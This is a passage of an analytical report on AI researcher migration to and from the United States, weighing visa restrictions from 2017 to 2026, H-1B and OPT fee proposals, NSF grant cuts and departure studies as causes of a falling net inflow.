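Europe is the only region for which a source reports moves in each direction. In 2024 the Berlin think tank Interface found that European countries were "losing significant AI talent" to the United States, according to Euronews' *The AI brain drain* (2026). But Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) reported that more AI workers were moving from the United States to Europe than the other way.

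The evidence for this reversal covers technology workers in general. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* cites data from Revelio Labs, which collects public career profiles and also supplied Interface's data. According to Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026), moves in both directions have declined since 2023, and the balance has "slightly reversed" because the number of Europeans going to America has fallen more than the number of Americans going to Europe. Europe's very small advantage comes from people staying at home.

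Interface's own count compares the AI workforce of 84 countries in April 2024 and September 2025. It covers about 1.6 million people and records where they were on each date, not their moves. Interface used a language model to sort profiles into three levels: people with some knowledge of AI, software and data professionals, and researchers and engineers who work directly with deep learning. In a test on 100 hand-classified profiles, the model was right 80% of the time.

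Science|Business reports that the number of researchers and engineers grew by 65% in Germany, to more than 17,000, by 87% in the Netherlands and by 117% in Italy, while France lost 45%. It adds that the method may account for some of the fluctuations, which seems very likely. For these figures to be accurate, Germany would have had to gain about 6,700 such people in 17 months, and nearly half of France's would have had to leave, change jobs or retire. When a model misclassifies one profile in five, a change in how people describe their work can have a large effect on a small category. French visa statistics also show a decline, but long-term talent visas fell by only 7.9%.

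In Interface's data, the United States still had the largest AI workforce, although its lead in researchers and engineers had narrowed. The share of its AI workers who took their first degree in India rose from 15.6% to 19.0%, while the share who took it in China fell from 10.6% to 7.7%.

The second of these findings seems to contradict Carnegie, which found that the share of the American research workforce with Chinese degrees had risen by 4 percentage points since 2022. But the two describe different groups, since most of Interface's 1.6 million people will never publish at NeurIPS. Leading researchers could be staying while ordinary engineers go home or stop coming.

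A drop in the Chinese-trained share of the American AI workforce from 10.6% to 7.7% in 17 months is hard to explain by migration. If the workforce stayed the same size, more than a quarter of its Chinese-trained members would have had to leave. If none of them left, the whole workforce would have had to grow by 38%. Interface acknowledges that its profile data cover China poorly, and a change in how many Chinese-trained workers keep a public profile could have produced part of the decline.

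### How many researchers leave

The best long-run evidence on departures comes from *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a machine learning model to match about 800,000 people who earned science and engineering doctorates from American universities between 1980 and 2019 to their later papers. They counted a departure if a graduate published from an institution in another country.

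About 10% of graduates had left within five years, 20% within ten and 25% within fifteen. Among those whose theses dealt with AI, between 20% and 30% had left within fifteen years. The overall rates have been stable for decades, but the top destinations in Asia changed from South Korea and Taiwan in the 1990s to China since the mid-2000s.

The figure of a quarter covers all graduates, including Americans, most of whom have no reason to leave. Foreigners have earned 40% to 45% of these doctorates since the early 1990s. If nearly all of those who left were foreign, about half of the foreign graduates left within fifteen years.

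People who stayed in the United States for at least five years had published slightly more than those who left, and patents cited their work more often. The United States also keeps some of the benefit when scientists leave. American organisations account for about 70% of the patent citations to work that scientists did before leaving, and 50% of the citations to work they did afterwards.

These rates apply only to graduates with at least five papers. The study can't track researchers who join a company and stop publishing, wherever they live. The last group graduated in 2019 and the data end in 2024, so the study provides a baseline for judging what happened in 2025 but can't show whether departures have increased since. Its classification of theses has a separate subfield for AI safety, trust and security, which could be used to calculate a departure rate for people trained in that work.

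Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) conducted a smaller, more recent study of whether tension between the United States and China was driving leading Chinese researchers home. Their Carnegie Endowment article, *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, returns to the 675 authors in MacroPolo's first sample. According to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), 100 of these authors were Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them were still doing research at American institutions when Sheehan and Zhuang checked again.

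At most 13% had therefore left in about six years, or a little over 2% a year, which is close to the rate Shvadron and colleagues found for science graduates in general. The sample was only 100 people, so the true share who stayed could be from about 80% to 92%. All of them were established researchers by 2019, so the result rules out a mass return of that generation, but not a change among students who arrived later. CSET's earlier study *Voices of Innovation* also found that 87% of leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad still had an American affiliation in September 2022.

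The main evidence that departures are increasing is Revelio Labs' *US Talent Is Quietly Exiting* (2026), which reports that the share of US-based workers taking jobs abroad has risen every year since 2021, with technology ahead of other industries. Interface puts the share at just under 3% in 2021 and nearly 6% in 2025.

These percentages are shares of the people who changed jobs, not of the whole workforce, so they can rise even if no more people leave. If 1,000 people change jobs in one year and 30 of them go abroad, the share is 3%. If 500 change jobs the next year and 30 go abroad, the share is 6%. American technology companies hired much less after the pandemic boom, so fewer job changes could explain part of the rise. CBS News adds that the data include people who work remotely from abroad for an American company, whom their employer has not lost.

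### The counts compared

The table sets the counts beside Zeki's. A dash means that the count does not measure the item.

| Count | Arrivals in the US | Departures from the US | US share | US stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeki, AI authors and inventors, 2017–2025 | Only net flow: down 89% | Only net flow | – | 220,520 in 2025 |
| Carnegie Endowment, NeurIPS authors, 2022–2025 | – | – | Down from 46% to 34% | Up by about half (estimated) |
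| LinkedIn, AI skills or jobs, 2024–2025 | Only net flow: up or down 14% | Only net flow | – | – |
| BCG, graduates with AI skills, 2024–2025 | Down at least 12% (inferred) | – | No gain in share of the world's AI migrants | – |
| Revelio Labs, technology workers, since 2023 | Down, from Europe | Down, to Europe | – | – |
| Interface, AI workers, 2024–2025 | – | – | Lead in researchers and engineers narrower | Largest of 84 countries |
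| Sheehan and Zhuang, 100 Chinese researchers, 2019–2025 | – | At most 13% in six years | – | – |
| Shvadron and colleagues, science doctorates, 1980–2024 | – | 10% in five years, 25% in fifteen | – | – |

The relevant counts, from Zeki and LinkedIn, both show that the United States still gains more AI workers from the world as a whole than it loses, though Europe may now be an exception. No count suggests that the number of AI researchers in the country has shrunk.

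A slowdown in arrivals is also fairly well supported. Zeki, BCG and Revelio Labs all found one, and only LinkedIn's data are compatible with an increase. But all these sources depend largely on online profiles, so they could share some errors. The US loss of share to China is large and began before the slowdown.

The size of the fall has no independent support. LinkedIn's net rate changed by about 14% in the year that Zeki's net flow fell by 80%, and BCG's data imply that arrivals fell by 12% or somewhat more. Part of this gap arises because net flow is a small difference between two larger numbers, arrivals and departures. If 2% of Zeki's 220,520 AI authors and inventors leave each year, in line with the studies of departures, about 4,400 people leave annually. Arrivals would then have had to fall by 21%, from about 6,000 in 2024 to 4,700 in 2025, to produce Zeki's net flows.

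If Zeki recorded fewer departures than that, the implied fall in arrivals would be steeper, at about half with 1,000 departures a year. Zeki could show the actual fall by publishing arrivals and departures separately. Both Zeki's figures and BCG's are consistent with a fall in arrivals of between an eighth and a half in 2025. Until more data is available, employers recruiting abroad should plan for a fall in that range rather than for the loss of nine candidates in ten.

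## How much of the fall visa policy explains

The 2025 visa restrictions can explain at most about a third of the fall in the AI Index series since its 2022 peak, and probably much less. The other two thirds came before the restrictions, while the federal government was easing its entry rules for AI workers. The restrictions have had a clearer effect on foreign students, most of whom the series does not seem to cover.

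Three tests help to judge whether a rule caused a fall in migration:

- Timing: the fall should start after the rule takes effect, or after people learn that it is coming.
- Comparison: migration should fall more among the people the rule covers than among similar people it leaves alone.
- Applications: consulates should refuse more people, or fewer people should apply.

Some effects take years to appear, so a rule that fails the timing test may still have had an effect. A doctoral student who was denied a visa in 2020, for example, would have reached the job market in 2025 or 2026. A rule can also pass all three tests even though something else caused the fall, as the pandemic did in 2020.

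### The rules from 2017 to 2024

President Trump's first travel ban, in January 2017, covered seven mainly Muslim countries. Courts blocked it, but the Supreme Court upheld a third version in 2018. That version kept out most travellers from Iran, Libya, Somalia, Syria and Yemen, all North Koreans and some Venezuelan officials. President Biden revoked it in January 2021.

Iran mattered most for AI, because it sends many graduate students in engineering. Iranian students could still get visas after extra screening, but their number at American universities fell by about 10% between the academic years 2017–18 and 2019–20, according to the Institute of International Education's yearly count. The number of all foreign students fell by about 2%. This comparison suggests that the ban reduced the number of Iranian students. But the ban can't explain the fall in the AI Index figures, since net flow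 was about 37% higher in 2022 than in 2017.

The ban also didn't drive out Iranians who were already in the United States. CSET found in 2019 that more than 90% of AI doctoral graduates from Iran, India, China and Taiwan stayed, compared with about 75% of those from Europe, and that these rates hadn't fallen in recent years. Many Iranian students held single-entry visas and risked losing their place if they visited home, which may have kept some in the country.

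Chinese researchers faced less formal pressure. The Carnegie Endowment describes actual and proposed limits on student visas from 2018 onwards, including talk of banning Chinese students altogether. Visa renewals took so long that some people didn't know whether they could finish their degrees. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Such pressure has no start date and leaves few refusals on record, so none of the three tests can measure it well.

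In June 2020 President Trump suspended entry for most people abroad who needed a new H-1B or L-1 visa, and for some J-1 visitors, arguing that they would compete with Americans who had lost their jobs in the pandemic. The suspension lapsed at the end of March 2021. State Department figures show how far the number of H-1B visas fell, and how strongly it recovered:

| Fiscal year (October to September) | H-1B visas issued abroad, including renewals |
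|---|---|
| 2019 | about 188,000 |
| 2020 | about 125,000 |
| 2021 | about 62,000 |
| 2022 | about 206,000 |
| 2023 | about 266,000 |
| 2024 | about 220,000 |

The suspension can't fully explain the low point. Consulates had closed to most applicants in March 2020, three months before the suspension began, and many operated at reduced capacity long after it ended.

Proclamation 10043, from May 2020, has lasted longer. It bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. President Biden kept it, and it has no end date. CSET estimated in 2021 that it could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year. Consulates refused about 2,000 visas under it in the 2021 fiscal year,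 so it passes the applications test. No one knows how many people never applied because of it.

The Biden administration otherwise loosened the rules. In January 2022 it added 22 fields to the list of degrees that qualify for the longer period of OPT, and explained how scientists and engineers could meet the criteria for the O-1A visa. O-1A petitions in those fields rose by about 30% that fiscal year. An executive order on AI in October 2023 directed agencies to speed up visas for AI workers. In December 2024 the State Department took China, India and more than 30 other countries off the list of countries to which some J-1 visitors must return for two years. President Trump revoked the AI order on his first day back in office, but this did not in itself undo the regulations and guidance agencies had already issued.

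### The restrictions of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration began its visa restrictions with students. In spring 2025 immigration officials terminated the records of several thousand foreign students, then restored most of them after a series of lawsuits. Consulates stopped booking student visa interviews from late May to mid-June, the busiest season, while the State Department prepared to check applicants' social media accounts. A new travel ban in June fully or partly covered 19 countries, including Iran, and this time it applied to students. In January 2026 the administration widened the ban to 39 countries, including Nigeria.

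In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for certain new H-1B workers. The usual cost had been $2,000 to $5,000, according to Reuters' *Trump extends push for US$100,000 H-1B visas by another year* (2026). The order exempted renewals and people already in the country on student visas, who make up a large share of new H-1B workers. Hindustan Times' *H-1B visa update* (2026) makes the common mistake of describing the fee as due on every petition.

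In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin ruled for 20 states that had challenged the fee, according to CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. He found it was an illegal tax on workers hired abroad, according to Bloomberg News' *Trump H-1B charge tests bounds of fee-setting authority* (2026). In July, a federal appeals court refused to suspend his order, Raymond reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (2026). A California judge then threw out the policies implementing the fee because the agencies had skipped required rulemaking steps, as Law360 reported in *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*.

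President Trump nevertheless extended the order to 21 September 2027. On the same day he called for closer scrutiny of companies accused of laying off Americans while using H-1B workers, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). The government can't collect the fee while Sorokin's ruling stands. The government's appeal was still open in September, as was one by the US Chamber of Commerce, which had lost its own challenge to the fee before another judge.

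In August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) proposed a replacement fee on a different legal basis. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a charge of $103,265 on every petition that counts towards the yearly cap, to help pay for the immigration system. Universities and many nonprofit or government research organisations would be exempt, Xinhua reported that month. DHS expects the fee to raise $8.8 billion a year. That is the fee multiplied by the 85,000 places under the cap, so DHS is assuming that all of them will still be filled at that price.

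Since February 2026 the H-1B lottery has favoured higher pay. A job at the highest of four official wage levels gets four entries in the draw, and one at the lowest level gets one. *美国H-1B新政* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that registrations fell from 344,000 to 212,000 in the first round under this system, and that nearly 40% were selected. Among those selected, the share with an American master's degree or higher rose from 57% to 71.5%, and only 17.7% were at the lowest wage level.

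The drop in registrations followed two earlier ones, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that employers were giving up on foreign workers. Eligible registrations had already fallen from about 759,000 to 470,000 in 2024, when USCIS stopped giving people extra chances if several employers registered them, and to 344,000 in 2025, when the registration fee rose from $10 to $215. Business Standard's *H-1B costs soar, prompting Indian IT companies to rethink US hiring* (2026) reports that Indian outsourcing companies were among those that cut back in 2026, relying more on visa extensions, transfers and local hires. Chowdhury's *H-1B FY2027* (2026) found that employers still filled all 85,000 places. A well-paid AI engineer already in the country probably had a better chance of an H-1B in 2026 than in any recent year.

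Until September 2026, foreign students could stay in the United States for as long as their course lasted. Those who arrive now get a fixed stay of up to four years and must apply to stay longer, Huxiu reports. They also have 30 days to leave after finishing, instead of 60. American doctorates usually take five years or more, so most new doctoral students will need an extension during their research. Students who were already in the country keep the old terms until they travel abroad and return.

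**The proposed fee on OPT.** DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published in October, would charge $70,000 for a graduate's first work permit and $30,000 for any later one. The fees for an AI graduate who wanted the full three years would total $100,000. The university would owe the money when it recommended the student for OPT. The public comment period closed on 9 November with nearly 9,000 responses (Alonso, 2026, *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*). DHS must answer them before it can issue a final rule, and students with permits approved before then will be exempt.

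The three fees fall on quite different people:

| Hire | $100,000 fee (blocked in court) | $103,265 H-1B fee (proposed) | OPT fees (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company brings an engineer from Bangalore on a new H-1B | Yes | Yes | No |
| A company hires a foreign graduate of an American university | No | Yes, when she moves to an H-1B | Yes |
| A university brings a postdoctoral researcher from abroad on an H-1B | Yes | No | No |
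| An exempt research nonprofit hires a foreign graduate of an American university | No | No | Yes |
| Any employer brings a researcher from abroad on an O-1A | No | No | No |

The OPT fee would probably matter most for AI research. It is the only one that would apply to almost everyone who comes to study and then stays to work, and universities and nonprofits would not be exempt.

### The AI Index series against the calendar

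In the AI Index, net flow to the United States fell from 324.6 people a month in 2022 to about 130 in 2024 and 26 in 2025. About 65% of that fall (195 of 299 people a month) came before President Trump returned to office, so measures introduced after his return can't have caused that part of the fall. A few people may have changed their plans after the November 2024 election, but only two months of the year remained.

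Proclamation 10043 and the travel bans, which are older measures, also fail the comparison test. They apply to people from China, Iran and other countries that the series hardly covers, so they can explain little of the fall in it. If they kept out many Chinese and Iranian researchers, that loss would be in addition to the 89%.

That leaves the drop of about 1,250 people over 2025. The $100,000 fee, the rule aimed most directly at workers abroad, took effect on 21 September and so applied for about 100 days of the year. If about 6,000 AI workers arrived in 2024, as a departure rate of 2% implies, about 1,700 would normally have come in those 100 days. The fee would have had to stop three quarters of them to explain the whole drop. If only about 2,600 arrived in 2024, as a lower departure rate implies, the fee would explain little more than half of the drop even if it had stopped all arrivals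 while it applied.

The real effect must have been far smaller, because the fee didn't apply to petitions filed before 21 September. That exempted most people who started new H-1B jobs in October 2025, since their employers had filed in the spring. The fee also didn't apply to people on O-1A visas, L-1 visas or green cards. The interview pause came early enough to affect the whole autumn intake, but it applied to students, who probably don't appear in Zeki's career histories until they have a job.

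An American visa rule should reduce migration to the United States more than migration to other countries. BCG's data imply that arrivals in the United States fell in 2025 by at least 12%, the worldwide decline, but they don't show how much more.

This evidence does not rule out visa policy as a cause of the decline before 2025. The closures of 2020 and 2021 may have raised the later peak, since people who would have moved in those years had to wait until consulates reopened. The H-1B figures show such a rebound, with more visas in 2022 and 2023 than before the pandemic. If Zeki's series contains the same backlog, part of the later fall was a return to normal. Comparing 2025 with 2017 avoids this problem, but there are no published figures for the years in between to show the trend.

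Green card queues could also have discouraged people without any new rule. They have grown longest for people born in India, the country whose net outflow in the series shrank so much. Slow processing and higher refusal rates are another possible explanation, and the student figures help in assessing it.

### Student visas, arrivals and enrolment

Consulates were turning away more students well before 2025. They refused 36% of F-1 applications in the 2023 fiscal year and 41% in 2024, the highest rate in a decade, according to State Department figures. The number of student visas they issued fell from about 445,000 to 401,000 over the same two years. Indians received 38% fewer in the first nine months of 2024 than in the same period of 2023. No new rule explains these changes, but applications from India had boomed after the pandemic, and consular officers may have seen more applicants who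 couldn't show that they could pay for their studies or planned to return home.

The fall steepened in 2025. Student arrivals in August, the peak month, were 19% lower than a year before, and arrivals from India were about 44% lower, according to the International Trade Administration. Colleges surveyed by the Institute of International Education that autumn reported 17% fewer new foreign students, after a 7% fall the year before. Of the colleges that reported a decline, 96% mentioned problems with visa applications.

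The timing is consistent with a policy effect, because arrivals dropped straight after the interview pause. India was not on any travel ban list, yet the number of students arriving from there fell much more than average. Indian applicants depend on a few very busy consulates, so three weeks without new appointments at the worst time of year could reduce arrivals more than a formal ban on a small country. The decline in 2024 shows that these policies were not the only cause.

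The enrolment figures most relevant to AI are those for computing degrees. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects enrolment records from American colleges, found that graduate programmes in computer and information science lost 27% of their students between autumn 2024 and autumn 2026. Visa trouble may explain some of that fall, since so many of these students are foreign. But undergraduate computing programmes lost 18% over the same period, even though most of their students are American and don't need visas. Undergraduate enrolment as a whole grew slightly in 2026. Many American students seem to have decided that AI was making computing a poor choice of degree.

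A rough calculation can separate the two causes. Suppose that six in ten computing graduate students are foreign, roughly their share of new AI-relevant doctorates, and that the number of American graduate students fell by 18%, the same as among undergraduates. The number of foreign students must then have fallen by about 33% for the total to fall by 27%. The foreign decline beyond 18% would account for about nine of the 27 percentage points, or a third of the total decline.

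That third could be too low. Graduates who can't find work often go back to university, so American graduate enrolment may have held up better than undergraduate enrolment, in which case foreigners account for more of the loss. But the fall in foreign enrolment isn't all due to visas, because a foreign student who borrows to pay for a master's degree has even more reason than an American to worry about finding a job afterwards.

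Most of the missing students were probably heading for master's degrees and engineering jobs. Doctoral students usually have their tuition paid and receive a stipend, and there are far fewer of them. The number of researchers should therefore fall by less than 27%, and any loss of doctoral students would not affect employers until about 2030.

### A survey of AI PhDs

The often quoted finding that 60% of non-citizen AI PhDs in the United States had significant immigration difficulties is older than almost all of these rules. It comes from a 2019 CSET survey, described in *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020). The survey had 254 respondents, who had earned doctorates at leading American AI programmes in the previous ten years. The 60% is about 41 people out of 69, a group so small that the true share could be from about half to 70%. The comparison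 figure of 12% for non-citizens working in other countries is about three people out of 24.

Respondents complained of high costs, long waits, excessive requirements and hostile staff. Among those in the United States who had difficulties, 44% said the trouble concerned a visa for a spouse or other family member, and more than three quarters said it made them more likely to leave. All of them were still in the country, however, and 74% of the non-citizens planned to apply for permanent residence or citizenship once they could.

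The 43 people who had left cited work and family more often than immigration. A job abroad was extremely relevant for 60% of them, family for 57%, and the immigration system for 33%. Aiken and colleagues also asked them to explain in their own words before showing them a list of reasons, and 23%, or about ten people, mentioned immigration. Of those who had left, 95% thought they were at least somewhat likely to move to the United States at some point.

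CSET's survey shows that the immigration system was a burden in 2019, when very few graduates left because of it. Difficulty that had been high for years can't explain a fall that began in 2022. A rise in difficulty could explain it, but measuring one would require repeating the survey, which CSET doesn't appear to have done.

Of the non-citizens working in the United States, 84% had been on Optional Practical Training (OPT) at some point, including 89% of those with green cards. A $70,000 fee at that stage would have applied to most of them.

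### The case for the restrictions and the case against

Supporters' first argument is about wages. A spokesperson quoted in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) called OPT a "pipeline for cheap foreign labor". This argument has some merit. Most students on OPT and their employers pay no Social Security or Medicare tax, which makes a foreign graduate about 8% cheaper to employ than an American on the same salary. The economists John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales estimated in 2017 that American computer scientists would have earned between 2.6% and 5.1% more in 2001 if firms had not been able to hire more foreign computer scientists during the 1990s.

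The same study found that immigration raised the output of the technology industry and lowered its prices, so consumers and many other workers gained. Its results are also about programmers during the internet boom, not researchers whom several companies are competing to hire. A flat fee does at least add proportionally more to the cost of low-paid workers. Spread over a three-year visa, $100,000 adds about 8% to the cost of a researcher paid $400,000 a year and nearly 50% to that of someone paid $70,000. But the person paid $70,000 is as likely to be a postdoctoral scientist as a junior programmer.

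Abuse of the programme is real, though its extent is unclear. DHS says it found 10,000 students on OPT working for "highly suspect employers", according to *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (Alonso, 2026). It also cites a television investigation that found more than 4,000 students who had used shell companies to fake their employment. Nearly 290,000 students had permission to work on OPT in 2024, so the 10,000 would be between 3% and 4% of one year's total. Working for a suspect employer also isn't proof of fraud. DHS hopes the proposed fee will make universities recommend only their best students.

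Alonso reports that the American Council on Education, which represents colleges, objects that the fee doesn't distinguish honest students from dishonest ones and creates a "pay-to-play" system. The Council warns that the fee could even encourage fraud. Checking whether employers exist would deal with shell companies more directly, without charging genuine students who have real jobs.

The security argument is the one most relevant to advanced AI. Proclamation 10043 rests on the claim that the Chinese government uses some graduate students to collect sensitive technology. The worry has some basis, since in 2024 federal prosecutors charged a Chinese engineer at Google with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. But he was an employee, and a rule based on students' university ties might well have let him in. The Carnegie Endowment notes that many of the other prosecutions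 of Chinese researchers collapsed on closer examination. It is hard to establish whether the proclamation has prevented any theft, because no one can observe what the people it kept out would have done.

Opponents point to the talent the country loses. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that favours more skilled immigration. IFP's *High-Skilled Immigration* argues that long waits for green cards, visa limits and constant uncertainty about the rules make it harder to keep AI workers trained at American universities. It acknowledges that at least 65% of each graduating class since 2000 has stayed.

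High stay rates make restrictions on entry more damaging than they look. If nine in ten Chinese doctoral graduates stay, keeping out a Chinese student usually means losing a worker for many years. At that rate, the 3,000 to 5,000 students a year whom CSET thought Proclamation 10043 might block would have added 2,700 to 4,500 people to the science and engineering workforce. By comparison, the American net gain in the AI Index's best year was about 3,900. Only some of those students would have worked in AI, and universities will have given many of their places to someone else, but the comparison suggests that the proclamation, whose effect doesn't show up in the series, may have lost the country more researchers than any rule whose effect does.

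## How much research cuts, job demand and rival countries explain

A weak job market for technology workers is the most likely of three further causes of the fall in migration between 2022 and 2024, because only the job market changed at the right time. The government began cutting research grants in 2025, too late to explain most of the fall, though foreign students are already losing places on doctoral programmes because of the cuts. Rival countries have recruited few AI researchers from the United States so far, and much of China's growth comes from people who never left China.

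The timing and comparison tests used for the visa rules also work here, because each cause should affect different people. Research cuts should reduce university places for Americans as well as foreigners. A hiring slump should reduce moves to companies, including those in other countries. If rival countries were drawing AI workers away, those countries should be gaining them.

### How a lost grant becomes a lost place

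American universities usually pay science doctoral students to teach or to work on a professor's research grant. In computing, many of those grants come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. NSF estimates in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) that it supported 40,200 graduate students and 4,500 postdoctoral researchers across all fields in the 2025 fiscal year.

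A lost grant leads to a lost arrival in several steps:

1. NSF cancels a grant, delays it or never awards it. At one university, proposals that NSF had chosen to fund waited 395 days on average, according to Agarwal (2026), in *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*.
2. The university pays its current students from its own reserves. They take longer to finish and occupy places that would have gone to new students.
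3. Departments make fewer offers. Some universities now let a department admit a student only if it already has the money, as Miller and Smith (2026), in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, report.
4. A foreign applicant without an offer can't apply for a student visa.
5. Five or six years later, employers have one fewer graduate to hire.

Individual professors make the same decision. One respondent in *Existential dread* (2026), a survey of physicists and physics students, had decided "not to take new students/postdocs this year".

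Foreign students depend heavily on grants because they are ineligible for many federal fellowships. *Graduate Training in Quantum Information Science and Engineering* (2026) notes that NSF's traineeships are open only to citizens and permanent residents, as are its Graduate Research Fellowships. In 2026 NSF gave a record 2,599 of those fellowships while awarding far fewer grants, which gave American students some protection from the cuts that foreign students lacked.

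The number of new computer science doctoral students has already fallen. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports a 15% drop in 2025 at departments it has followed since 2020, which took in 1,446 people, down from a peak of 1,714 in 2021. The association found that foreign applications for computing doctorates rose from 15,469 in 2022 to 29,071 in 2025, so a lack of interest from abroad was not the reason for the drop. Some of the increase in applications may come from people applying to more universities.

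Visa trouble could also have kept out students who had received offers, but that should have lowered the foreign share of new students. Where the survey recorded residency, about 70% of new computer science doctoral students in 2025 were foreign, compared with 66% of all computer science doctoral students. This suggests departments cut places for everyone, though the foreign share of new students may have fallen from an even higher level in 2024.

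The evidence for autumn 2026 is clearer. Miller and Smith report that 55 leading research universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants than the year before, across all subjects. They accepted fewer Americans even though applications from Americans rose by 3%, which visa rules can't explain. Foreign applications fell by 21%, probably more because of immigration policy than because of funding. Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding, but physics departments give a similar account. More than half of the physics programmes that planned smaller intakes for autumn 2025 cited lost or uncertain federal funding, according to the American Institute of Physics report *Estimated Decline in New Graduate Physics Program Enrollments, Fall 2025* (2025).

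### What Congress enacted and what NSF awarded

President Trump proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half in 2026, and again in 2027. Congress rejected the 2026 cut. The table gives the amounts in millions of dollars by fiscal year, from NSF's latest request and its *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 proposed | 2026 enacted | 2027 proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
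| NSF in total | 9,060 | 8,826 | 3,903 | 8,750 | 3,963 |
| Computing directorate | 989 | 933 | 346 | no breakdown in the request | 346 |
| AI, across all directorates | 636 | 965 | 655 | no breakdown in the request | 655 |

Congress also told NSF not to cut any directorate more than 5% below its 2024 level, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). For the computing directorate, that would mean at least $940 million, slightly more than it had in 2025. Spending on AI did better than spending on computing as a whole. It rose by 52% between 2024 and 2025, and the 2026 proposal would have kept it just above its 2024 level. NSF warns that the AI figures may overlap with other topics, so part of the increase may come from relabelling existing work.

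New grants fell sharply despite the stable budget. Agarwal reports that the computing directorate had made 474 awards in the fiscal year by 5 July 2026, compared with an average of 838 by the same date in 2021 to 2024. *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature*, gives an expected total of about 6,100 new grants for the year across NSF, which would be 46% below the 2021 to 2024 average.

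NSF made fewer new grants for two main reasons. It put about $1 billion into a central account that its core grant programmes couldn't use, most of it for a new programme in fields such as AI and advanced materials. It also began paying for most new grants in full at the start, and paying off older ones early. For example, a three-year grant of $600,000 used to take $200,000 from the first year's budget. Now it takes the whole $600,000, so the same budget starts only a third as many grants. The effect should be partly temporary, since NSF will have fewer instalments to pay in later years.

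Grant Witness, a project that tracks disrupted research grants, found the same pattern in 2025 (*The NSF is on Track for its Worst Year in Generations*, 2026). It reports that NSF spent its full appropriation that year, but that the budgets of new projects fell by more than 25%, to about $6 billion. In 2026, according to the science news magazine Eos (2026), NSF cut the budgets of some programmes by up to 30%, apparently in defiance of Congress's limit. Nine days before the fiscal year ended, NSF was still more than $1 billion behind on its grants (Ryan Quinn, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*, 2026).

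These cuts can explain very little of the fall in the AI Index series. About 65% of the fall since 2022 came before 2025, and the series probably doesn't include students until they get a job. It should include postdoctoral researchers, but NSF pays for few of them in computing. The computing directorate has about a tenth of NSF's budget, which suggests it funds about 450 of the 4,500 postdoctoral posts. If universities had cut a quarter of those 450 posts in 2025, and all of them would have gone to newcomers from abroad, the loss would be about 110 people. Net flow fell by about 1,250 that year. Other federal agencies also fund AI research, but their cuts would have to be much larger to explain the rest of the fall.

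The greater risk is to future arrivals. Under the 2027 budget proposal, NSF would support 13,000 graduate students instead of 40,200, and 1,000 postdoctoral researchers instead of 4,500. Congress has already rejected one similar budget, but universities that fear it might pass this one have reason to admit fewer students now, because admitting a doctoral student commits them to several years of funding.

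### Departures and plans to depart

Research cuts could also drive out scientists who already work in the United States. Many of the best-known figures on this measure intentions rather than departures. In a March 2025 *Nature* poll of more than 1,600 scientists, 75% were considering leaving, according to Michigan Public (2026), but people worried enough to leave were probably more likely to respond. Scientists in the United States also sent 32% more applications for jobs abroad in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to AAU. Applications are stronger evidence than opinions, but one scientist can send many, so the increase doesn't show how many more scientists applied.

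A survey by Azoulay, Sadun and Scur compared young biomedical researchers' plans before and after the funding changes. The share of non-citizens who were likely to stay fell by 30.8%, and the share of citizens by 15.8%. However, according to Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026), the "before" figures relied on respondents recalling how they had felt six months earlier, and people upset by the cuts may remember having been more settled than they were.

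The best measurement of departures comes from physics. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey 2026), from the American Institute of Physics, reports where new graduates were living in the winter after their doctorate. Among non-citizens, 16% of 2023–24 graduates had left the country, compared with 29% of 2024–25 graduates. Among Americans, the share rose from about 5% to almost 12% over two years. American visa rules don't apply to Americans, so funding, or politics more generally, must account for some of the increase among them.

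Mulvey did not ask graduates in the survey why they had left. The share leaving had also been close to the 2025 level at other times in the past thirty years, and one researcher told AIP's news service that it would take another year or two of data "to really know". Physicists may have fewer well-paid alternatives to academic research than AI specialists, so departures among AI graduates have probably risen less.

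The total is hard to estimate from other measurements. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, cites a survey in which 13% of 1,000 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health said their laboratories had lost researchers to other countries. That percentage would be the same whether each of those laboratories had lost one person or ten.

At least 85 scientists moved full-time from the United States to Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and November 2025, more than half of them in 2025, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025). The article also gives a total of about 850 since 2011, an average of nearly 60 a year, compared with about 46 a year since the start of 2024. The two counts come from different newsrooms and may use different definitions, but they don't show that departures to China have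 accelerated.

### The technology slump after 2022

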